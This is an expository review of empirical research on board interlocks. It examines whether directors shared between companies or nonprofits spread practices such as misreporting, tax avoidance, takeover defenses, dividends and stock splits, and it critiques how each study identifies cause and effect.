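Another approach is to compare companies before and after a tie begins. Dharwadkar, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *The initiation of audit committee interlocks and the contagion of accounting policy*, found that companies' special items became more alike after the companies began to share an audit committee member. Special items are unusual gains or charges, such as the cost of closing a factory. This design accounts for similarities that existed before the tie, but not for the possibility that a company planning a restructuring recruited a director who had just overseen one.

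### Who gets caught

A study based on restatements counts only companies that corrected their accounts, and investigators who find misreporting at one company may then check others that share its directors. Suppose 5 percent of companies begin to misreport each year, whether or not they share a director with a known offender, and one in five of these misreporters eventually has to restate. If investigators look harder at companies that do share a director with an offender, and catch two in five of the misreporters there, 2 percent of tied companies will appear in the data and 1 percent of the rest. The odds ratio would be 2.02, the same as Chiu and colleagues found, even though no board had influenced another. The result for audit committee chairs has the same weakness, since an investigator would have particular reason to check a company whose audit chair also served at an offender.

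Chiu and colleagues found a significant effect even when they counted only ties between companies in different industries. That makes shared industry practices a less likely explanation, but investigators can also follow a director across industries. Dechow and Tan also identified backdating through restatements, so the same objection applies to their result for law firms.

*Report Links Common Directors To Spread Of Remuneration Abuse*, by the pay consultancy Guerdon Associates, cites a study in which more than 40 percent of 120 companies under scrutiny for the timing of their options had directors in common. It adds that regulators were testing the theory that directors had spread the practice. If so, regulators may have found some of these companies by looking at shared directors, which would inflate the percentage. Studies that infer backdating from share prices avoid this problem because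 they apply the same test to every company, investigated or not.

### Low taxes

The same advantage applies to taxes, because researchers can calculate from published accounts what share of its profits a company pays in tax. A company that earns $200 million before tax and pays $30 million in cash taxes has a cash effective tax rate of 15 percent. Outsiders can see the low rate but often can't see how the company achieved it, so a director who knows the method has something to offer another board. Brown and Drake, in *Network ties among low-tax firms* (2014), found that companies with more board ties to low-tax companies had lower cash tax rates.

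These ties mattered more when the two companies had similar operations. One would expect this if directors passed on tax methods, since a method that suits a drug company's patents may be useless to a supermarket chain. But similar companies also qualify for the same deductions, so they would pay similar tax rates even without sharing a director.

*The Relationship between Board Interlocks and Corporate Tax Avoidance*, a Taiwanese study, found stronger effects for ties through executives, who know their own company's tax methods firsthand. Ties within a corporate family had a strong effect, and ties between companies with the same auditor also seemed to matter more. But the auditor could have advised both companies, and a common owner could have told both to use the same scheme. Companies in the same family also tend to put their executives on each other's boards, so the result for executives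 may partly reflect common ownership.

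## Takeover defenses after changes in state lawsuit rules

Companies that share directors resemble each other in governance and in how much tax they pay, but they may have been alike in both before they shared directors. Bouwman (2011), in *Corporate Governance Propagation through Overlapping Directors*, argued that selection and influence both occur. Companies try to choose directors whose other boards have practices like their own, which she called the familiarity effect. Those directors then move the company toward the practices of their other boards (the influence effect).

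Companies that share directors match imperfectly, because they also choose directors for reasons other than familiarity. Bouwman used this to separate familiarity from influence. Suppose a board with 14 members recruits a director whose other boards average 10. Familiarity can explain why the gap is only four, but not why the board shrinks to 12 after she arrives. Her influence is a possible reason. Bouwman found that companies with common directors did converge in this way.

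Gaps between companies that share a director can also narrow without either company influencing the other. An unusually large board may shrink toward the average, which brings it closer to its directors' other boards because most of those are nearer the average already. A company may also decide to shrink its board first and then recruit a director who is used to small boards. A better test needs an event that changes practices at one company for reasons unrelated to the directors it shares. New state laws on shareholder lawsuits seemed to provide such an event.

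### Universal demand laws

In a derivative lawsuit, shareholders sue directors or executives on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. After Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch, for example, shareholders sued the bank's directors for failing to disclose Merrill's losses, and the bank received $62.5 million in a settlement. Directors rarely want their company to sue them, so if shareholders could show that asking the board to sue would be futile, courts let them sue without asking.

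Universal demand laws removed this exception, so shareholders must always ask the board to act before they sue. If a committee of disinterested directors refuses, courts generally defer to it. Georgia and Michigan passed the first of these laws in 1989, and 21 more states followed by 2005.

The laws resemble a natural experiment because individual companies did not choose when their state would act. Each law applies to companies incorporated in that state, so a director can sit on one board that is subject to a new law and another that is not. Because the states acted in different years, researchers can also separate the effect of a law from changes that reached the whole country at once.

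The connection between lawsuits and takeover defenses is less obvious. In 2019 the economist Ian Appel reported that companies added defenses after their states passed universal demand laws, presumably because managers who worried less about lawsuits felt freer to adopt policies that shareholders dislike. He measured this with the entrenchment index, which gives a company one point for each of six provisions:

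- a poison pill
- golden parachutes
- a classified board, where shareholders elect only some of the directors each year
- a requirement for more than a simple majority to approve a merger
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
- limits on their power to amend the corporate charter

A one-point rise in the index therefore means one more provision of any kind. A golden parachute counts as much as a classified board, although a classified board can force a hostile bidder to win elections at two annual meetings before taking control of the company.

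### From Georgia to Virginia

*Peer Effects in Corporate Governance Practices* (Foroughi, Marcus and colleagues, 2022) used the laws to test whether shared directors spread these defenses. Nguyen, one of the four researchers, included an earlier version in his 2017 dissertation, *Essays on Corporate Finance and Governance*, where he illustrated the method with two imaginary directors.

Ms. X sat on the boards of one company incorporated in Georgia and another in Virginia. She joined both before Georgia changed its lawsuit rules in 1989, so neither company can have chosen her because of the change. Virginia did not change its own rules until 1992, so for three years she could see how the Georgia company responded while the Virginia company was still under the old rules. If the Virginia company then added more takeover defenses than other Virginia companies without such a director, she may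 have been the reason. Mr. Y joined both boards between 1989 and 1992. The Georgia company may have recruited him because of the new rules, so the researchers measured the experience of directors like him separately.

The researchers gave each board a score for its directors' experience of the laws. A director like Ms. X counts as 1 in the year Georgia passes its law and as 0.64 three years later, because they assumed that the influence of the experience fades. They added up these values and divided by the size of the board. Nguyen calls the rate of fading largely guesswork, but a faster rate gave similar results.

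This score served as an instrumental variable, a factor that changes the tied companies' defenses and can affect the focal firm's defenses only through them. The researchers first used the score to predict the average entrenchment index of the companies where the focal firm's shared directors also sat. They then tested whether this predicted index, instead of the actual one, was related to the focal firm's index a year later. Tied companies may have similar defenses because they chose like-minded directors, but that similarity should not affect the prediction because it is unrelated to when a state passed its law.

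With a single instrument, the result is roughly the instrument's effect on the focal firm divided by its effect on the tied companies. The table shows this for the dissertation's 11,814 company-year observations from 1990 to 2006. The first two columns give the estimated change when the share of directors with experience of the laws rises from zero to half.

| | Tied companies | Focal firm | Ratio |
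|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment index | 0.62 points | 0.22 points | 0.35 |
| Chance of having a poison pill | 19.4 percentage points | 9.8 percentage points | 0.51 |
| Chance of having a classified board | 13.0 percentage points | 6.9 percentage points | 0.53 |

The dissertation's full two-stage estimate for the index was 0.34. Marcus, another of the researchers, gives the final figure as 0.333. If every tied company added one defense, about one in three focal firms would add one too. If only one of a focal firm's five tied companies added a defense, their average index would rise by 0.2 points and the focal firm's by about 0.07.

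Few boards would have half their directors exposed to a new law. If one director in ten had been exposed, the figures in the table imply a rise of about 0.04 points, or one extra defense for every 23 such boards. A simpler comparison in the dissertation also found a small effect. In the five years after a law, companies with exposed directors added about 0.1 points more than companies of similar size and initial index that had no exposed directors.

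Golden parachutes provide some further evidence that directors mattered. The score predicted a rise of about 22 percentage points in parachutes at the tied companies, larger than the rise in pills, but pills and classified boards accounted for most of the effect on focal firms. This difference makes a common cause less likely, as in Davis and Greve's comparison from the 1980s.

In an ordinary regression without the instrument, tied companies were significantly alike in their classified boards and bylaw limits but not in their pills. This is puzzling because, if directors spread pills and selection made tied companies even more alike, the relationship should have been stronger in the ordinary regression than in the one with the instrument.

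### Learning or career incentives

The effect was larger when the shared director sat on the governance committee, which usually reviews a company's takeover defenses. It was also larger on boards whose members held many other seats, and smaller on boards with experience of takeover attempts. Directors had more influence if their other companies had few defenses before the law and therefore more room to change afterward.

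Learning would explain most of these results. A board that has never faced a hostile bid has more to gain from a colleague's experience, and busy directors may have little time to study the question themselves. A director whose other company changed a great deal also has more to report.

Career incentives could also explain some of them. In Levit and Malenko's model in *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance*, some companies want directors who side with shareholders and others want directors who side with managers. If most companies are of the second kind, a director improves her chances of another seat by supporting takeover defenses. Foroughi and colleagues found that companies became more likely to recruit directors from companies with management-friendly policies after their state passed a universal demand law. Ms. X might therefore support a pill in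 Virginia because it would help her reputation in Georgia, even if she had learned nothing new about pills.

Two results in the dissertation fit this account. The effect was significant at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and at those where institutional investors held few shares, but not at other companies. Directors who want to please managers would have most reason to do so where managers are powerful and shareholders are weak. But a director who had simply learned about defenses would also find it easier to get them adopted at such companies.

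Comparing directors near retirement with those still seeking board seats would help separate the effects of learning from those of concern for reputation. Both groups can learn, but only those who want more seats have much reason to care about their reputation with managers.

The distinction also affects how to interpret 0.333. The two-stage method assumes that Georgia's law affects the Virginia company only through the Georgia company's defenses. If the law changes Ms. X's career incentives, she may support a pill in Virginia even if the Georgia company adopts no defenses. She would still influence the Virginia board, but not because of the Georgia company's defenses.

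### Lawyers, investors and rivals

Georgia's law might also affect the Virginia company without Ms. X's involvement. A law firm with clients in both states could draft new defenses in response to the law and offer them to all its clients. The researchers compared companies incorporated in the same state in the same year, which removes the effect of any advice that reached all of them equally, but not the influence of a law firm that happened to advise both of Ms. X's companies. However, such a firm would have no particular reason to be more persuasive when she sat on the governance committee, so the result for committees makes this explanation less likely.

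Takeover defenses might also spread through investors. Nguyen acknowledges that institutional investors could respond to the laws in ways that affect both companies. *Traveling Governance Effect of Shareholder Activism* presents evidence that shared investors can spread a practice independently of board interlocks. Companies tended to adopt clawbacks, which let a company recover pay from its executives, after other companies with the same activist investors did. However, activist investors generally favor clawbacks and oppose takeover defenses. Shared directors had a significant effect only where institutional investors held few shares, which also suggests that investors were more likely to block defenses than to spread them.

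Competition between rivals is harder to rule out as an explanation. If the Georgia company adopts a pill, a bidder who wants to enter its industry may turn to a competitor in Virginia, which then needs a defense. The researchers controlled for laws in states bordering each company's headquarters state, but rivals may be much farther away. A useful check would be whether the Virginia company also responded to Georgia rivals with which it shared no director.

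### Whether the laws changed takeover defenses

The method also works only if the laws changed takeover defenses at the companies subject to them. Ahn, Patatoukas and Solomon (2025) concluded in *Universal Demand Laws Did Not Increase Management Entrenchment* that the evidence does not support this.

Part of the problem is the data. Appel used surveys by Institutional Shareholder Services, as did Foroughi and colleagues. These surveys came out every two or three years and did not record when a company adopted a defense. For example, if a company adopted a poison pill in early 1991 and its state passed a universal demand law in 1992, the pill would be missing from the September 1990 survey and present in the next one, in July 1993, so it would look like a response to the law.

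Ahn and colleagues looked up when companies had actually added their defenses. The 2023 manuscript of their article covers 110 companies subject to the laws. Twenty of them appeared to have added a defense between the last survey before the law and the first one after it, but 13 of the 20 had done so before the law took effect, leaving only 7 that added one afterwards. When Ahn and colleagues corrected the dates in Appel's analysis, the effect of the laws was indistinguishable from zero.

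The companies seem to have had other reasons to adopt the defenses. Solomon, Ahn and Patatoukas (2022), in *Identifying Corporate Governance Effects*, report that the 20 companies' shares had trailed a benchmark by as much as 38 percent over the two years beforehand. A low share price attracts bidders. Most of the defenses also came at least a year before the law, and the poor share performance makes it less likely that managers were simply anticipating the law.

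Researchers disagree even about whether the laws reduced lawsuits. Nguyen cites an early draft by Appel in which derivative suits fell by a third after the laws, while Ahn and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Donelson and coauthors that found no detectable change. Ahn and colleagues add that shareholders usually challenge takeover decisions through direct suits, which the laws do not cover.

Ahn and colleagues name Foroughi and colleagues' study among those that rely on the disputed link. If the laws had little effect on defenses, they can't explain why the tied companies' index rose by 0.62 points in the first stage. The rise in classified boards is especially hard to explain, because pills and parachutes made up 21 of the 23 provisions that the 20 companies adopted. Ahn and colleagues stopped at the first survey after each law, so they would have missed any defenses added later, but later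 adoptions seem unlikely to account for so large a difference.

A director could still have helped spread a poison pill from a company that adopted it because its share price had fallen. But share prices may have fallen at the same time at companies that shared a director, giving each a reason to adopt a pill without her influence. The instrumental variable was supposed to exclude such common causes. Until someone repeats the interlock study with the correct adoption dates, its estimate is better treated as an association than as the causal effect of a shared director.

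### Peer groups that companies choose

Boards can also follow companies with which they share no director. Most large American companies publish a list of "peers," originally to show that their execut*pay* was in line with other companies'. Nili (2026), in *Peer Group Governance*, collected these lists for S&P 1500 companies from 2005 to 2021 and tested whether companies also follow their peers' governance policies.

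Companies have much freedom to choose their peers. A typical list has between 14 and 17 peers, but American Airlines named only six in 2019, while the energy company Sempra named 126. Companies also use the lists to defend policies unrelated to pay. In 2024 American Tower, which owns communications towers, opposed making it easier for shareholders to call a special meeting. It pointed out that more than 65 percent of its 23 peers had rules at least as strict or did not let shareholders call one.

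Nili found that a company was more likely to change a policy after its peers had made the same change. This held for board independence and gender diversity, classified boards, and proxy access, which lets shareholders put their own board candidates on the company's ballot. The relationship was stronger when companies named each other as peers. Nili also replaced each company's peers with the ten companies closest to it in market value in the same industry. These did not have a similar effect, so size and industry alone don't explain the result. In interviews, directors, chief executives and company lawyers also told him that peers influenced their boards' discussions of governance.

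Nili says these results do not prove causation, and selection is a particular problem because companies choose their own peers. A company that plans to drop its classified board can name peers that are moving in the same direction, and a company that wants to keep one can name peers that have kept theirs. The ten substitute companies don't solve this problem, since the company did not choose them. A stronger test would use peers that the company named years before the policy became an issue.

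Peer groups and interlocks may also overlap, since a director can suggest one of her other companies as a peer. Peer groups are less likely to explain Foroughi and colleagues' results, because their data end in 2006 and the use of peer groups grew substantially after 2005. For more recent years, researchers would need to measure both. A director may still be the first to mention a policy, but her colleagues can now check whether companies in their published peer group have adopted it.

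## Dividends, share issues and stock splits after directors reach retirement age

Many companies expect directors to leave the board at a set age, usually 70, 72 or 75. When a director who sits on two boards reaches that age, the tie between the companies often ends for a reason that has little to do with either company's plans. Shi (2025), in *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions*, used these retirements to test whether companies become less likely to copy each other once they stop sharing a director.

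Shi's study, an unpublished paper from Columbia University, examines eight actions that boards control at American public companies from 1994 to 2023. The actions are starting or stopping a dividend, raising or cutting it by at least 20 percent, announcing a share buyback, issuing new shares, and splitting shares forward or in reverse. A forward split replaces each share with two or more cheaper ones, and a reverse split does the opposite.

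Shi gives the example of Bill Campbell, who sat on the boards of both Intuit and Apple. Intuit paid its first dividend in late 2011, and a few quarters later Apple resumed paying dividends after a 17-year break. Campbell may have argued for this, but Apple had built up a lot of cash by then and might have paid a dividend anyway.

### How the retirement test works

Shi followed 39,951 pairs of companies that shared exactly one director, starting when the tie began and continuing after it ended. The tie was still active in about half of the 1.17 million quarterly observations. A pair counts as mirroring an action in a given quarter if one company takes it that quarter and the other took it within the previous 16 quarters.

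Shi used the shared director's age as the instrumental variable. In the first stage, Shi estimated that the chance of an active tie falls by 9.5 percentage points once the director turns 72. For forward splits, the results imply that mirroring falls by about 0.10 percentage points per quarter at that age. Dividing this by the fall in ties (0.095) gives an estimated effect of just over 1 percentage point per quarter for an active tie.

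Ties fall by only 9.5 points because many companies have no retirement age, use a different one or make exceptions. In 2023, 69 percent of S&P 500 companies had a retirement age, compared with 37 percent of companies in the much broader Russell 3000. Boeing raised its limit from 65 to 70 in 2021 to keep its chief executive. Boards that can change their own limits to keep directors they value have some control over when a tie ends. Shi therefore used the same age for every director instead of each company's own limit.

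The model also includes two sets of controls (fixed effects). One compares each pair of companies only with itself at other times, which removes the effect of any lasting similarity between them, including whatever led both to choose the same director. The other compares pairs that link the same two industries in the same quarter, so that a boom in one industry is not mistaken for influence. A shared law firm or investment bank is also less of a problem than in the studies of poison pills, since it would normally keep advising both companies after the director reaches retirement age.

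### Large effects on rare events

The table gives Shi's estimates in percentage points per pair per quarter, with standard errors in brackets. The model for the last column also controls for the director's age in years.

| Action | Average rate of mirroring | Effect of an active tie | Effect with age control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a dividend | 0.05 | 0.27 (0.10) | 0.14 (0.07) |
| Large dividend increase | 0.6 | 1.01 (0.52) | 0.30 (0.36) |
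| Issuing new shares | 0.7 | 0.64 (0.37) | 0.32 (0.24) |
| Forward split | 0.2 | 1.07 (0.28) | 0.38 (0.17) |
| Stopping a dividend | 0.03 | 0.04 (0.07) | 0.01 (0.05) |
| Large dividend cut | 0.1 | 0.25 (0.16) | 0.12 (0.11) |
| Announcing a buyback | 1.6 | 0.17 (0.78) | −0.61 (0.53) |
| Reverse split | 0.05 | 0.05 (0.09) | 0.02 (0.06) |

In the main model, the effects on starting a dividend and on forward splits are significant at the 1 percent level. The effects on large dividend increases and share issues are significant only at the 10 percent level, and the other four are not significant. Shi suggests that companies mostly use reverse splits to keep their share price above the stock exchange's minimum, which would leave a director little to influence.

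An effect of 0.27 percentage points is more than five times the average rate at which pairs mirror a new dividend, which is 0.05 percent. This is too large to describe a typical tie. If every active tie added 0.27 points, the average across all observations would be at least 0.14 percent, even if companies without a tie never mirrored each other. For forward splits, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.54 percent, while the actual average is 0.2 percent.

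The estimates may be large partly because the method measures the effect only in pairs whose tie ended because of the director's age, and directors who stay until 72 may have more influence than others. But the estimates may also be too high because companies age along with their directors. If companies split their shares more often when they are young and growing, pairs will mirror fewer splits by the time the director is over 72, whether or not the tie has ended. Controlling for age cuts the estimate for splits by almost two thirds and the estimate for new dividends by about half. Both remain significant at the 5 percent level, but the estimates for large dividend increases and share issues do not. The smaller figures are more believable, though they are still at or beyond the limit of what the average rates allow.

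Without the instrument, Shi found that pairs of companies were no more likely to mirror each other on any of the eight actions while they shared a director, and were significantly less likely to on five of them. Shi attributes this to like-minded companies having less need for a tie. This explanation is not fully convincing, because comparing each pair with itself already removes the effect of lasting similarity.

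The way Shi dated ties may also have contributed. If a director persuades a board to split its shares but retires before the split happens, it counts as mirroring without a tie. This would make active ties look less influential than they are.

### Checking whether departures alone explain the results

When a shared director retires, the company loses a board member as well as its tie to the other company. The replacement may be younger and have different views on dividends, which could reduce mirroring even if the retiring director had never told either board about the other. To check this, Shi looked at pairs of companies whose tie had already ended. If a director's 72nd birthday affects mirroring only by ending ties, it should make no difference in these pairs.

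In this placebo test, none of the four actions with an apparent effect showed a significant change at age 72, but not all the estimates were close to zero. Mirroring of large dividend increases fell by 0.11 points in pairs that no longer had a tie, about as much as in the whole sample. Mirroring of forward splits fell about two fifths as much as in the whole sample. These estimates are imprecise, so the test neither confirms the problem nor rules it out.

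The test also starts after the director has left at least one of the two boards, which is too late to measure the effect of the departure. A better test would examine companies that lost a different director of the same age while the shared director stayed. If those companies also stopped mirroring their partners, board turnover would be the more likely cause.

Shi also tested whether ties make companies more active in general. For most actions they did not, but an active tie made either company 1.8 percentage points more likely to make a large dividend increase in a given quarter, whether or not the other had made one. The effect on large dividend increases is therefore the least secure of the four apparent effects.

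Adding controls for other links between the companies hardly changed the results. Two of these controls offer little reassurance, because only about one observation in a thousand involved a customer and its supplier or two companies targeted by the same activist hedge fund. The control for shared investors is more informative, because about a third of the observations involved companies with a common shareholder that owned at least 5 percent of each.

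### What companies did after a partner acted

Shi also took each company with a partner that had acted and matched it to a company of similar market value in the same industry that had no such partner. Neither company had taken the action in the previous eight quarters. Over the 16 quarters after the partner acted, the tied companies were more likely to start a dividend (by 0.13 percentage points a quarter), make a large dividend increase (0.43) or split their shares forward (0.27).

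Shi puts these increases at 40, 44 and 36 percent of the sample averages. But those averages include the earlier quarters, when by design neither the tied nor the matched companies had acted. Relative to the matched companies' rates in the later quarters, the increases are closer to 30, 33 and 26 percent. Roughly 7 percent of the matched companies would start a dividend within four years, compared with 9 percent of the tied ones.

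This design cannot show whether the two groups were already moving apart before the partner acted, because Shi selected only companies that had not yet acted themselves. A tied company might have been closer to paying its first dividend from the start. The sample also favors companies with stable boards, because the shared director had to stay on the tied company's board for the full 16 quarters. The event study is weaker evidence of cause than the retirement test, but its estimates are more realistic in size.

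Shi then asked whether investors expect companies to follow their partners. Companies whose partners had made large dividend increases later outperformed matched companies by 0.12 percent a month, while those whose partners had split their shares lagged by 0.29 percent. Shi concludes that investors overlook board ties. Lasting differences between companies with and without shared directors could produce the same returns, so these results add little to the evidence of influence.

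### Busy directors and busy boards

A tie had roughly a third less effect on new dividends, large dividend increases and forward splits when the shared director sat on more than three boards. A director with six seats has less time to make a case at any one company. Shi's result is compatible with Foroughi and colleagues' finding that takeover defenses spread more readily to busy boards, because their finding concerns the board that receives the idea rather than the director who carries it.

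A director with many seats also has more companies to draw on, so each company may matter less even if her total influence is just as great. When she leaves a board, she becomes less busy, so it is hard to separate the effect of her workload from the effect of losing the tie.

Shi concludes that long-serving outside directors who are not too busy drive the results, but the evidence on long service is mixed. Directors with at least four years on a board had more effect on forward splits, but the other significant differences were for dividend cuts and buybacks, where ties had no clear effect overall.

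A company was more likely to follow its partners when independent directors made up an above-average share of its own board. Shi found that shared directors had about the same effect whether or not they were executives, but the shared director was a top executive of the company in only about 6 percent of the observations. Most of the sample therefore consists of outside directors, whom Haunschild left out of her study of acquisitions.

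Sitting on the finance committee also made little difference. By contrast, chairing the audit committee mattered for misreporting, and sitting on the governance committee mattered for takeover defenses. Shi's explanation is that the full board decides on dividends and share issues, so a director doesn't need a committee seat to make her case.

### Deaths, retirements and clashing meetings

*Corporate Networks and Peer Effects in Firm Policies* (Patnam, 2011), a preliminary study of all listed Indian companies between 1998 and 2010, used deaths and retirements differently. Suppose a company shares directors with four others, whose investments grew by 2, 4, 6 and 8 percent, an average of 5 percent. If the director it shares with the fastest-growing one dies, the average for the remaining three falls to 4 percent. If the company then slows its own investment, it may have been following the companies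 with which it shared directors.

When partners' investment in shares and other securities rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ), growth in a company's own investment rose by 0.16 standard deviations. For executive pay, the figure was 0.05. Companies with stronger ties were also more likely to hold the same stock. Patnam controlled for the direct effect of losing a director, which Shi's main model does not do. However, the lost partner was not a random company, because only the timing of the death is a matter of chance. A company that had planned to invest heavily may have chosen partners that did the same.

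The effects on investment and pay came from partners in other industries and were close to zero for partners in the same industry. Patnam suggests that companies ignore what they hear from competitors. Industry booms would probably have produced the opposite pattern, so this is some evidence that the directors mattered.

Another approach looks at ties that could not easily form. Cheng and co-authors (2021), in *Social Learning in Information Technology Investment*, used clashes between annual shareholder meetings as an instrument for board interlocks. According to Shi, they argued that a director cannot readily serve two companies that meet at the same time. The instrument works only if clashes are unrelated to how much the companies spend on technology. Meeting dates are less random than directors' deaths, because companies with the same financial year tend to meet in the same season and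 a board can move its meeting to suit a director it wants.

### Judging one chief executive against another

A shared director can also affect a company without getting it to copy anything. In *Interlocked Benchmarking*, Chen, Duchin and Fich (2025) studied whether directors judge a chief executive by how the company performs compared with the other companies on whose boards they sit. If a company's shares return 5 percent in a year, it is the worst of the three for a director whose other companies returned 10 and 15 percent, but the best for a colleague whose other companies lost money.

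A study of 2,590 large American companies between 1997 and 2019 calculated the share of each company's independent directors for whom it was the worst performer of the companies they served. When that share was one standard deviation higher, the chance that the board forced out the chief executive that year was 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 2.5 percent. The relationship held after controlling for the company's own returns and those of its industry.

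Directors also attended more reliably at their worst-performing company. They were 0.6 percentage points less likely to miss more than a quarter of its meetings, a drop of about half from the usual rate. For this result, Chen and colleagues compared directors on the same board in the same year, so the company's troubles can't explain it.

A test of whether the directors themselves affected chief executive dismissals used 409 directors who died, fell ill or retired from all their boards. While these directors served, a chief executive was more likely to be dismissed if the company did worse than the other companies on whose boards the director sat. After the directors left, this comparison no longer predicted dismissals, and the difference between the two periods was significant. If a lasting business link between the companies had explained the pattern, it would have continued after the directors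 left.

Bank shares fell further than most in the 2008 financial crisis, so a director who also sat on a bank's board was less likely to see her other company as the worst performer. After the crisis, companies with such directors became less likely to dismiss their chief executives than similar companies without them. There was no such difference after the dot-com crash, which did not hit banks in the same way.

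These comparisons seem to have led to some poor decisions. When the company was the worst performer for at least half of its independent directors, its shares fell by an average of 3.4 percent around the announcement of a dismissal. When it was the worst for fewer than a quarter, they fell by 1 percent. Profitability also declined more after dismissals in the first group. Chen and colleagues infer that directors use comparisons with their other companies as a mental shortcut, although some of the companies that dismissed their chief executives may have had deeper problems that a new one could not fix.

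Unlike Shi, they found stronger effects for busier directors. This may be because directors save time by judging a chief executive against a convenient comparison, but need time to persuade a board to pay a dividend. The measure may also explain part of the difference, because the worst of six companies usually performs worse than the worst of two.

The results are good evidence that a tie can influence a board, but the two companies don't have to behave the same way. Strong returns at one company may lead the board of the other to dismiss its chief executive, while the first company keeps its own.

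### Ties between rivals

Patnam found that competitors had little influence on each other's investment and pay. But competitors that share a director may have more to gain from coordinating prices, which is why Section 8 of the Clayton Act restricts such ties. The restriction depends on each company's competitive sales, meaning its revenue from products that compete with the other's. Under the 2023 thresholds, it applied if these sales exceeded $4,525,700 and 2 percent of total sales at both companies, and 4 percent at at least one.

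Suppose one company earns 3 percent of its $1 billion in sales from products that compete with a rival's, and the rival earns 5 percent of its $200 million in sales from competing products. The two companies are not allowed to share a director, but they would be if the rival's share were also 3 percent. Regulators have to work out these figures case by case, and until recently they rarely looked for violations except when reviewing mergers. The rule also doesn't stop directors of two rivals from meeting on the board of a third company.

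Gopalan, Li and Zaldokas (2026), in *Board Connections, Firm Profitability, and Product Market Actions*, identified rivals from the product descriptions in companies' annual reports. They found 1,493 cases between 1999 and 2018 in which a company gained a direct interlock with a rival, and 4,085 in which it gained an indirect one. In the following three years, gross margins (the share of sales left after production costs) rose 0.8 percentage points after a direct interlock and 0.4 after an indirect one, relative to similar companies. Ties to companies that were not rivals had no such effect.

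A company that expects higher profits may find it easier to recruit a director with experience in its industry. Gopalan and colleagues therefore looked at indirect interlocks that arose without any change on the company's own board. Suppose company A shares a director with company C, and a director of A's rival then joins C's board. A now has an indirect interlock with its rival. Profits rose by a similar amount in these cases, so the company's choice of directors is unlikely to explain the increase.

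They also used store data on 2.7 million consumer products. After two rivals began to share a director, prices rose 0.22 percentage points a quarter faster in the product categories where they competed than in the same companies' other categories. Comparing products within a company rules out company-wide causes such as higher wages or a new chief executive. But the result is based on only 52 new direct ties between rivals. For the 778 indirect interlocks, the difference was 0.06 points.

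These ties may have weakened competition without spreading any practice between companies. Gopalan and colleagues, for example, found no significant effect on governance practices. That is only weak evidence that the ties didn't influence governance, because companies may become more alike by moving in opposite directions, leaving the average unchanged.

Two studies examine Italy's ban on interlocks among financial companies. Gopalan and colleagues cite one, by Barone and coauthors (2025), in which banks that had shared directors charged lower interest on loans after the restrictions. This suggests that the ties had helped keep rates up. The other, *The value of firm networks*, reports a benefit from connections. Share prices rose around the ban's announcement at companies that it left more central in the board network, especially those that few analysts followed. Investors apparently expected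 these companies to gain from better access to information. The price rise doesn't show what information directors would carry or whether any company would change its behavior.

Cabezón and Hoberg (2025), in *Leaky Director Networks and Innovation Herding*, studied how intellectual property leaks between rivals through connected directors. A company that learns about a rival's technology this way may copy it, which gives the rival less reason to develop more. Gopalan and colleagues found no significant change in patents after rivals became connected, but companies introduced about two fewer new products a quarter after a direct interlock. They attribute this to weaker competition, since companies that coordinate have less need to defend their market share. Leaks could also have contributed, because a new product earns less if a competitor knows about it in advance.

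## Nonprofit boards

Charities, foundations, universities and many hospitals are nonprofits, which may earn a surplus but have no owners to receive it. They share directors with one another and with companies. Researchers have studied these ties much less than ties between companies, and mostly to learn whether a well-connected board brings in money. Few have tested whether a shared director spreads a practice from one nonprofit to another.

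### How nonprofit boards differ from company boards

Shareholders who dislike a board's decisions can vote against the directors, sell their shares or accept a takeover bid. *Non Profit Organizations Should Prioritize Governance in Board Selection Decisions* (2022) points out that the people with a stake in a nonprofit have no such powers. This should make it easier for shared directors to spread practices, because a director who has persuaded the rest of the board rarely needs anyone else's approval. Similarly, takeover defenses seemed to spread mainly to companies where institutional investors held few shares. But because nonprofit boards face no hostile bids, they can put off a decision for years. A shared director may therefore influence fewer decisions at a nonprofit than at a company, but have more influence on each.

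Many nonprofit directors are unpaid. They have less to gain from another board seat, so career incentives should spread practices less than they do among companies. Prestige and business contacts may still make some seats attractive. Unpaid directors with full-time jobs may also defer to a colleague who has dealt with a question elsewhere, although that colleague will have little time to make her case. The lack of pay probably makes practices slightly less likely to spread.

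On many nonprofit boards, the directors choose their own successors without an outside vote. They are likely to choose people they know, so nonprofits that share directors will often have been alike already. This makes it harder for researchers to separate selection from transmission. These existing relationships may also strengthen transmission a little, since directors listen more readily to people they trust. Urban Institute's *Nonprofit Governance in the United States*, based on a 2005 survey of charities with at least $25,000 in annual receipts, suggests that rapid growth in the number of nonprofits may have increased competition for board members. If nonprofits respond by recruiting the same people, practices will have more ties to spread through.

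Donors often sit on the boards of organizations they support. The nonprofit leaders surveyed for *Non Profit Organizations Should Prioritize Governance in Board Selection Decisions* reported that their boards gave priority to people who could donate. A charity will find it hard to ignore advice from a director who pays for a tenth of its budget, so practices from other organizations should spread more readily when donors on the board bring them. But a board that recruits for wealth may end up with directors who know little about running a charity and have few useful practices to pass on.

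In the 2005 survey, 21 percent of nonprofits reported buying or renting goods, services or property from board members, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Financial Transactions with Your Board*. If a director's accounting firm keeps the books of two charities, their accounts may look alike because the same firm does the work, even if the director never discussed accounting at a board meeting.

A nonprofit's results are also harder to measure than a company's profits. Galaskiewicz and Wasserman (1989), in *Mimetic Processes Within an Interorganizational Field*, described this problem for donors. A company that gives money to a homeless shelter doesn't use the shelter itself, so it can't easily tell whether the shelter is any good or whether the city needs more beds. If the gift does some good, the company may not find out for years. It therefore has reason to copy other donors it trusts.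 The same argument applies to a charity's board, which can't use sales to judge a new program. Uncertainty should therefore make practices more likely to spread through shared directors, as Haunschild expected for the prices companies pay in acquisitions. It also helps bad practices spread, because a director whose other charity ran a useless program may still think it worked.

### Money, collaboration and practices

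Suppose the same person sits on the boards of a homeless shelter and a food bank. A foundation that supports the food bank gives the shelter a grant, the two charities start to share a warehouse, and a year later the shelter adopts the food bank's policy for protecting whistleblowers. The shared board member may have helped bring about all three, but only the policy is a practice that spread from one charity to the other.

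Any number of charities can adopt the same whistleblower policy, but a foundation has a limited budget. If it funds a shelter because the two share a director, another charity may get nothing. Shared directors could therefore have a large effect on which nonprofits receive money without making nonprofits behave more alike.

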